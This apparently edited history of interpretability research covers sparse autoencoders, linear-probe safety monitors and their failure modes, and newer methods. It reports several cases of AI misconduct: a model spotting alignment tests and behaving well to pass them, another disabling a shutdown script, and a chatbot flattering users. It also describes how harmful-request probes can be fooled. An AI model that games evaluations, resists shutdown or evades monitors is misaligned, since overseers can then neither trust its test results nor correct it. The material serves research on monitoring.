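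In the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, people bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten by May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no," but eight was a high bar, and the market did not measure how close researchers came.

One of Cunningham's co-authors made a more technical criticism in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pointing out that the Golden Gate Bridge latent clearly stands for the bridge only when it is very active, which they estimated at less than 10% of the time. When the latent is active at its typical strength, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. An alarm based on the programming-error latent would therefore go off constantly, and raising its threshold would make it miss real errors. Another co-author replied that weak activations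 affect the model's output less, so counting every activation equally exaggerates the problem. This reply helps when the goal is to explain what a model mostly does, but a safety monitor also has to catch weak signals.

The same critic looked for counterparts to 22 safety-related latents from Anthropic's smallest SAE in the published list for the largest, and found them for only 7. One reader was 80% confident that a full search would find more, since the list was probably incomplete, but that search required Anthropic's help.

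*A Is for Absorption* tested many SAEs on identifying a word's first letter, a task where the right answer is always known. Latents that seemed to have a single clear meaning failed to activate on some words that fit that meaning. A latent for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for lions has absorbed that information. If the same thing happened to a latent for deception, its failure to activate would not show that the model was being honest.

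By the end of 2024, some of the method's main developers were reviewing its progress. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Nanda (2024) set out to assess how well SAEs had worked over the previous year and what their biggest problems were.

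## March 2025: Google DeepMind reports negative results and steps back from sparse autoencoders

By early 2025 researchers had spent more than a year making sparse autoencoders (SAEs) larger and more accurate, but few had checked whether SAEs did any practical job better than older tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs for free, did check. In March 2025 the team (Smith and colleagues) reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers and take much less compute, and that it was turning to other research.

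### Linear probes and unfamiliar data

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes how to build a linear probe. A researcher picks a layer of the model, records the activations there for a few hundred labeled prompts, and fits a weight w to each activation x. To detect harmful requests, the probe computes

score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + … + b

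P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. A prompt with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 then scores 2, which means an 88% chance that it is harmful. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same, so running a probe takes very little compute. The main limitation is that the researcher has to know in advance what to look for and have labeled examples of it, whereas an SAE needs no labels.

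Researchers often grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75.

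A probe can get a perfect AUROC without detecting harm. If every harmless prompt in a collection is a question and every harmful one is a command, a probe that detects question marks will score perfectly, even on prompts from that collection that the researcher held back from training. Out-of-distribution testing uses examples of a different kind from the training data, such as prompts from other sources. Such testing matters a lot for a safety monitor because attackers will try wordings that its developer never collected.

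### What the team expected

A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of numbers, so it has many ways to pick up accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few SAE latents to have far fewer. They assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had a latent or a small group of latents for each concept. A small probe would then have to rely on those concepts, so it should stay more accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

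The team also ran the test for a broader reason, because it thought that if SAEs were eventually going to help people detect deception, they should already make some useful task easier. It chose a task that other people cared about and where it thought SAEs might have an advantage. It would have been encouraged even if the SAE had performed slightly worse than the probe, provided that the SAE was doing something different.

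### The experiment

The researchers studied the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 and read its activations at layer 20. They took training prompts from two public collections, one of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most were role-play scenarios. A prompt kept its "harmful" label whether or not the jailbreak worked. The researchers also put harmful requests inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a text, and labeled these prompts harmless. A probe that only detected alarming words would misclassify them.

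The out-of-distribution prompts came from other sources and included harmless requests that chatbots often refuse by mistake, as well as jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from the training data. The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 in training and 1.0 in validation | AUROC of about 0.999 |
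| Probe on a single SAE latent | much worse, even on the training prompts | worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 SAE latents | nearly perfect | distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 to 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

The small SAE probes did fine on familiar prompts but lost ground on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would have an advantage. The last row suggests that this was partly because the SAE had discarded information the task needed. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction can use everything the SAE preserves about the activations, but it still ranked about 5% of unfamiliar pairs wrongly, compared with about 0.1% for the probe on the original activations.

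Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs were at an unfair disadvantage because Gemma Scope's training data contained no conversations with the chat model. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probes and, in some cases, brought the best single latent close to the probes' performance. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about equally well. Several other variations made no clear difference, though the team thought its measurements might be too noisy to detect one.

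The SAEs did help the researchers find mistakes in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training collections seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental formatting differences before the final comparison. That also helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks and then failed on unfamiliar prompts. The final scores therefore somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

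### Other negative results

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the largest parallel study, tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers picked whichever of five standard classifiers did best on validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved performance on the test data. With plenty of training data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also did not improve performance when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. With many wrong labels in the training data, SAE probes did no better than an ordinary linear probe.

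Kantamneni and colleagues also tried eight tasks with unfamiliar test data, and the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One latent that seemed to represent living rooms mostly responded to the English words. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single task about misuse of biology. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while most of Kantamneni's probes used only the last token. When Kantamneni's group copied this approach, SAE probes beat the standard ones on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. The group then built a better ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt, and the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and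 Engels write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that SAE results repeatedly looked promising only until they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from small Gemma models. Switching the relevant latents off did nothing, but forcing them to negative values whenever they became active removed much of the knowledge. This did more damage to answers about unrelated school subjects, but less to predictions of ordinary web text, than an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights.

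The fourth result concerned steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it talks about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores 0.

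| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAEs did badly at both detection and steering, but linear probes steered even worse, so the study does not show that probes are better in general. Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from the published descriptions of their latents, which another language model had written. Choosing latents with labeled examples instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 achieved by counting words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better descriptions might help.

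Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, in which linear probes detected deceptive behavior better than SAE probes.

### From the results to the decision

The Google DeepMind team called its results disheartening but said they did not by themselves justify a change of direction. Detecting harmful intent might just be a poor task for SAEs, the team reasoned, and failure on one task is weak evidence about others. The team gave more weight to the overall pattern of results, in which SAEs had failed to beat simpler methods at probing, unlearning and steering, and had succeeded mostly on narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). If SAEs were a big step forward, the researchers argued, it should not be so hard to find a task where they clearly win.

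This argument depends on how often researchers had seriously tried to use SAEs for practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues, who knew the same literature, found few studies in which SAEs helped with such a task, but also "surprisingly few" in which they failed. Most researchers had been measuring sparsity and reconstruction instead. A lack of successes would have been much stronger evidence after dozens of serious attempts than after a handful.

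The four studies were also not fully independent of one another. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the Google DeepMind experiment and Kantamneni's paper, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the experiment and Farrell's paper. Wu's group was at Stanford, but its experiments, like most of the others, used the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a flaw in those SAEs could have affected nearly all the results. Kantamneni's group partly addressed this risk by repeating its main tests on a Llama model with SAEs from another source. These researchers had also built their own work on SAEs, so they had little reason to want them to fail.

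Nanda explained his reasoning in an exchange on X that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, copied into the comments on the team's post. Besides the failed applications, he listed defects in the SAEs, such as missing concepts and the absorption of general latents by more specific ones. He said his team disagreed about how much the probing experiment should count. He would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than linear probes, but he thought a large gap meant they had failed to find the right concepts. Conmy wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work.

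The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. It called the field somewhat overinvested in them because it thought such a large investment had made most sense when that transformation still seemed likely. It planned to study models built to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how models change during training. It set out a wider change of strategy that December.

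The team said it would keep using SAEs as a tool and might return to studying them if someone made progress on their main defects. It did not tell others to stop studying SAEs, but it asked those who continued to spend less time improving sparsity and reconstruction scores and more time finding out why SAEs fail at practical tasks. It was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to the training method that seemed to reduce absorption.

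### Four explanations for the failure

Smith and colleagues offered four explanations and guessed that the truth was a mixture.

| Explanation | What it would mean for SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts | Even a perfect SAE would lose this test, so better training would not help |
| The SAE's latents match the relevant concepts only roughly | Better SAEs might succeed |
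| Some of the relevant concepts are missing from the dictionary | Better or more complete SAEs might succeed |
| The dictionary contains accidental patterns as well as real concepts | SAE probes might succeed if people removed the misleading latents |

The first explanation could count against SAEs, because people want to detect things like harmful intent, and a tool that cannot isolate them is of limited use. It could instead mean that "harmful" is a fuzzy idea that depends on who does the labeling. But the team noted that, in that case, it is odd that linear probes did so well on unfamiliar prompts from other sources.

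There is better evidence for the second and third. The "living room" latent that failed in French matched its concept only roughly, and the probe on the SAE's reconstruction shows that the SAE lost relevant information. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data whose true features were all known. Three of the four found only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. SAEs may do better or worse on real models, but the result makes it more plausible that the team's SAEs missed important concepts.

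Accidental patterns probably explain less. The team had already removed the ones it found from its data. Kantamneni's group tested the idea more directly by having a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropping the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052. Those gains were much smaller than the losses from the unfamiliar data.

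### Was the test fair?

One commenter on the team's post called the experiment unfair because it started from a human concept with clean labels, and finding such a concept is what a linear probe does. An SAE's reconstruction also contains less information than the activations it came from, and a probe on 20 latents uses only part of that information. The commenter suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own version of harmful intent, which could agree with the human version 98% of the time. The SAE would then do poorly on the test even though it described the model accurately. A better test might use SAEs to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

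Marks made a related objection, arguing that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might not generalize any better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few concepts. He thought this was worth testing but had never seen a strong reason to expect it. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should outperform ordinary probes.

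Kantamneni's study drew similar criticism. For nearly all its tasks, it used activations from one layer, chosen because ordinary probes worked best there on average. If the model represents a concept clearly only at another layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak signals from the chosen layer, but an SAE probe with few latents can't. One respondent conceded that this favored ordinary probes but doubted that it made a big difference.

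These objections are convincing as a defense of SAEs as descriptions of a model, but less so as a defense of SAEs as practical tools, because a developer who wants to block harmful requests needs to detect the human concept of harm, even if the model's own concept is different. The objections also do not address the unlearning and steering results.

The linear probes' near-perfect score deserves some suspicion too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that detected malicious prompts with over 98% accuracy on data similar to their training data, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The probes' accuracy often collapsed on new datasets, and one probe caught none of the harmful requests in one of them. When the researchers replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent, such as changing a question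 about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes still flagged most of the prompts.

Google DeepMind's training data was better in this respect because it included alarming text in harmless prompts. The two studies also measured different things. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts. If every score drops on new data, the ranking can stay perfect while the cutoff that worked in training misses nearly every harmful prompt. Developers have to choose a cutoff when they deploy a probe, so an AUROC of 0.999 does not guarantee that the probe will detect harmful prompts reliably.

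Tsatsos trained probes on a set of prompts in which the harmless examples also contained alarming words, such as questions about "killing" a computer process. On new prompts, the probes still flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Neither of these studies tested SAEs, so they don't show that SAEs would have done better. But they cast doubt on the Google DeepMind team's hope that developers could already use linear probes for many kinds of monitoring with little compute.

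### Discovery and later results

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all come from probing, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher names a concept and the method has to act on it. SAEs are more useful, they say, when nobody knows which concepts matter. For example, a researcher who wants to know which properties of a headline predict clicks can use an SAE to get thousands of candidates to check. A linear probe cannot do this, because it needs the concept in advance. They cite Google DeepMind's decision as an example of what they consider excessive pessimism.

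The team had already said that SAEs were promising for exploration, so the disagreement is mostly about how valuable that use is. SAEs also need to be compared fairly with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. Kantamneni's group used an SAE latent to find mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that an ordinary probe could identify them too. The SAE was quicker to use because its latents already had descriptions on Neuronpedia, and it can reveal several patterns at once, while a probe reveals only one. Marks added that ordinary text search had worked well in an exercise where teams looked for a model's hidden goal.

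Marks himself saw most of the value of interpretability elsewhere. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They found the latents related to gender and switched them off without labeled data that separated gender from profession, which few other methods can do. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

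Some later results were more favorable to SAEs, even on tasks with known concepts. A month after the Google DeepMind post, Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, a study from OpenAI, found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when little computing power was available for monitoring. In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen returned to the steering benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents to topics using tags people had put on forum posts, instead of descriptions from a language model. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the latents that best matched a tag, at most 50 at a time. This showed that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but a developer may not find one for a particular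 concept.

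## 2025 to 2026: what interpretability researchers did next

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, other researchers had to decide how much to change their own plans. They argued first about SAEs and, by December, about whether anyone should still try to understand a neural network completely.

### Whose hopes had failed

Tom McGrath, a cofounder of the interpretability company Goodfire, replied on X that the decision confused him. He said he cared about the goal rather than SAEs in particular, and wanted tools that find structure in a model without labels because he thought people could learn something new only this way. Nanda answered that the original hopes for SAEs had been much bigger. People had wanted SAEs to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, to represent each one crisply, and ideally to break down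 a model's activations completely. Nanda still found the first of these hopes promising, and said his team had tested the others.

Marks, who works at Anthropic, distinguished evidence against SAEs from evidence against interpretability. If an SAE reconstructs activations poorly or its latents are blurry, that counts against SAEs. If an ordinary tool does the same job better, that counts against interpretability, because fewer tasks need it. Marks considered linear probes ordinary tools when people use them only as classifiers, without studying what the probe has found. In his view, the March result counted against interpretability as a whole, so a reader who responded by moving from SAEs to another interpretability method may have drawn the wrong lesson.

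Marks also thought that how disappointed people should be depended on what they had expected. Some researchers had hoped for "enumerative safety," a plan to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangers. That plan needs a complete and accurate catalog, and Marks agreed that its supporters "probably do have a big update to make." He had less to revise because he had treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, loosely tied to the model's workings. He quoted his notes from April 2024 to show that he had been betting on rough understanding well before the negative results.

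He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's value to discovering problems nobody expected. He saw more value in using it to supervise a model when no available data can isolate the bad behavior. For example, when people are right, a model that tells them what it believes is correct gives the same answers as one that tells them what they already believe. People can't label the examples that would distinguish the two, because those are the ones they get wrong. One commenter doubted that this would happen often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

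### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Nanda had already lowered his expectations in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, where he argued that the problems with interpretability look no easier to solve than the problems with testing a model from the outside. He still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 his team went further and gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

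The team now starts from a "North Star," an intermediate goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models, where it will be clear if they fail. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, one proxy task is to suppress that behavior in a current model.

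The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference between their activations while the model ran:

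v = activations(test prompt) − activations(real-user prompt)

steered activations = activations − k × v

The strength of the change is set by k. Suppose a layer has two activations, which are (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the real-user prompt. Then v is the difference between them, (2, 0). If the activations during a safety test are (2.5, 4), steering with k at 1 subtracts v to give (0.5, 4), which removes the signal for "test" and leaves the second activation unchanged. With steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector might have caused the bad behavior because it contained some misalignment, but the Google DeepMind team thought this unlikely.

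In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept like being tested. A year later, SAEs did no better than a steering vector made from one pair of prompts. The team now says it made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress with sparsity and reconstruction scores. Nobody knew how much reconstruction error was acceptable or what reducing it would let people do. In the first six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable, but it learned much more once it tried to use them. In his December talk, Nanda called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations nobody had considered, but said they did worse than simple methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

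The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without using any interpretability tools.

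Google DeepMind called on others to join it, arguing that its advice also suited outsiders because simple methods need less computing power. It said newcomers could have a large impact more easily by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs. It denied that it had changed course to prove its usefulness to Google and said it had plenty of freedom to pursue long-term work, though outsiders can't check either claim. The team also credited people outside the large labs, including Stephen Casper, who had asked for practical comparisons since at least 2024, so some of the ideas it recommended to outsiders had come from them.

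An outside review, *Balancing rigor and utility*, endorsed the change but warned that the harder researchers optimize for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to diverge from the real goal. Google DeepMind had itself given the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model thinks "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every serious deception. The team's remedy is to keep checking whether success on the task would still mean progress toward the goal, which requires the kind of judgment that proxy tasks were meant to reduce the need for.

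### OpenAI's bet on full understanding

Within days, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led its work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the alternatives to two ways of fixing software: adding print statements, which reveal one fact at a time, or using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

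Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanation of those parts and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of this test, which leaves a lot of room for measurable progress but also shows how far away the goal is.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models that are easier to understand from the start, instead of untangling ordinary ones afterward. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

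The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether the model ends a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

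Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. In simplified form:

signal = opening brackets / tokens so far

Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the signal is above 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list has two opening brackets and a signal of 0.2, while a simple list has one and a signal of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's signal has fallen to 0.05, and the model closes it incorrectly. The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error in the whole model, and they were right. Google DeepMind counts this kind of prediction as a valid proxy task in its post, so the two approaches can overlap.

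The method is far from working on commercial models. Gao and colleagues could not keep their sparse models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they expect that sparse models will never match the best ordinary ones because training them is so inefficient. They spent about a day of work on each of three circuits, chosen because the circuits looked simple. They have early results on linking a sparse model to an ordinary one to help explain the ordinary model. They also released their models and code, so outsiders can continue the work without training their own.

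One commenter thought full understanding was impossible because an AI system contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and asked why Gao wouldn't call his approach pragmatic if he would settle for good but incomplete explanations. Another argued that pragmatic tools are more limited because training a model against a detector rewards it for evading detection, while a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Gao admitted that the goal might be unreachable and said he was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Researchers at OpenAI were still pursuing the ambitious agenda after Google DeepMind turned away from it, and one commenter was glad that the two companies were trying different things.

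### Discoveries that nobody can plan

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the pragmatic turn. He wrote in a comment that people who ask which projects will prove useful within ten years will avoid the open-ended questions that lead to major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

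Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on the March post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Another commenter agreed and expected that partial measures could greatly reduce the risk even if nothing would "solve" alignment. Ngo doubted that partial measures reliably help and wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. They disagreed about how hard alignment is, and no result about SAEs could settle that.

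The Google DeepMind team had already conceded part of Ngo's point. It agreed that some of the field should do basic science, though its members disagreed about how much. But it thought researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than the results justify, because they enjoy it. It suggested exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that confirms the insight. Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with less structure and uses such tasks mainly as a final check.

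The organizers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at the NeurIPS conference that month asked David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, for his opinion of the pragmatic turn. Bau (2025) answered in *In Defense of Curiosity* with a story about Venetian glass. Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen made lenses for spectacles, which were extremely useful. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope. He showed the Venetian senate ships through it, and the senate doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter.

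A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he wanted to contribute to the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to mention Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. This weakens the story as an argument against Google DeepMind's approach, since Galileo had a question that his observations could help answer, though he would still have failed a test of practical usefulness.

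### Track record and reputation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had wanted a much larger cutback than Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAEs. In May 2025, he and Hiscott cited that decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* as part of a case against the whole field. The newsletter edition overstated the decision, saying that the company was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website correctly mentions only SAEs.

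Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that AI models, like the weather, are too complex to explain piece by piece. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and a summary short enough for a person to understand will leave out the rare cases where accidents happen. They also listed earlier methods that had disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers needed months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. They wrote that attention to the field should depend on this record, not mainly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They recommended studying patterns across many neurons, a competing approach that Hendrycks had helped develop.

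Hendrycks repeated the charge in a comment on Google DeepMind's December post, blaming a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of the field. He was surprised that many readers disagreed. One replied that a few people have far more impact than others, so giving them extra attention can be reasonable. None of this shows whether researchers deferred to Olah or found his results convincing, and the two would look much the same from outside.

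Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answered skeptics of this kind in August 2025, ahead of a meeting on the field's future organized by Goodfire and Anthropic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He had also seen experts dismiss neural networks as a dead end before they became dominant, and he worried about steering people away from something important.

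But Potts conceded that interpretability had not yet done much for safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, no one used mechanistic analysis. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 is closer to the success story that Potts said he lacked, though the method required very little understanding of the model. Potts advised the field to find more concrete successes and to diversify beyond AI safety. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* is more confident that people can build understandable frontier systems, but the company's business depends on this being possible.

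### New evidence about SAEs

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) strengthened the case against SAEs' usual scores. In a test where some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of its four kinds of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other kinds recovered only 3 of 3,200, so the choice of training method clearly matters. But in the more realistic test, all four mostly found the most common features, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behavior.

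The researchers then trained SAEs on activations from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, and compared them with SAEs whose dictionaries or activation patterns they had kept fully or partly random. In one version, each latent's direction could turn no more than about 37 degrees from its random starting point. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
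|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variation explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model could explain the latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's own concepts. It does not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing real, because the trained parts of the partly random SAEs may have compensated for the random parts. At ICML 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues added a reason to distrust the second row in particular. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, they found that these automatic scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the scoring, so comparing scores between papers can be misleading.

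SAEs did better in audits, where researchers look for problems without knowing what they are. Google DeepMind counts Anthropic's exercise in finding a model's hidden goal among the useful applications of SAEs. But it notes that the teams received training data with a few obviously suspicious documents, which a good search tool could also find. In its real audits, Lindsey's team combines dictionary features with probes, steering and other methods, so it is hard to tell how much the dictionaries contribute.

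Google DeepMind also kept releasing SAEs for others to use. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model has a version adapted to the chat model, which addresses a weakness that the March experiments had exposed in the first Gemma Scope. The company's official post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), shows how a user can change a model's answers with the tool. When asked about its preferences, the model normally replies that it has none, but with its "pirate" latents turned up, it replies that it loves plunder.

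### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, explains how these natural language autoencoders work. One model, the verbalizer, reads a list of activations h and writes a paragraph about them. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the paragraph and tries to recover the activations:

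text = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(text)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

People have to work out what an SAE's latents mean, but here the description is already in words.

Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude recognizes tests. Dubach reports that the descriptions indicated Claude thought it was being tested 26% of the time on a set of coding problems, 16% of the time on safety tests involving destructive actions, and under 1% of the time in conversations with real users. Claude rarely said this, so a developer who read only its answers would have missed it.

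The descriptions may not be accurate, though, because training rewards the verbalizer for text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not that text would give a reader the right idea. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer could add inferences that are not in the activations, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes a growing group of such methods, which use one opaque model to explain another.

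In 2026 these methods became an example in a broader criticism of the pragmatic turn. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers who follow Google DeepMind's advice do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but then have to compete on practical tasks with methods that skip this work. The projects that survive will therefore be those that improve a metric, even if nobody learns anything about the model. Natural language autoencoders could fail at both understanding the model and practical use, since they offer no traceable explanation and may invent the thoughts that a safety team is looking for.

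Google DeepMind's post contains a partial answer, because it lets a project succeed by making a correct prediction instead of beating a rival tool. For example, researchers who claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusals could test the claim by removing that direction and seeing whether the model stopped refusing. This protects understanding as a goal in principle, but the effect in practice depends on what employers, funders and reviewers reward, and Yogesh may be right that a better score persuades them more easily than an insight does.

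### What people worked on afterward

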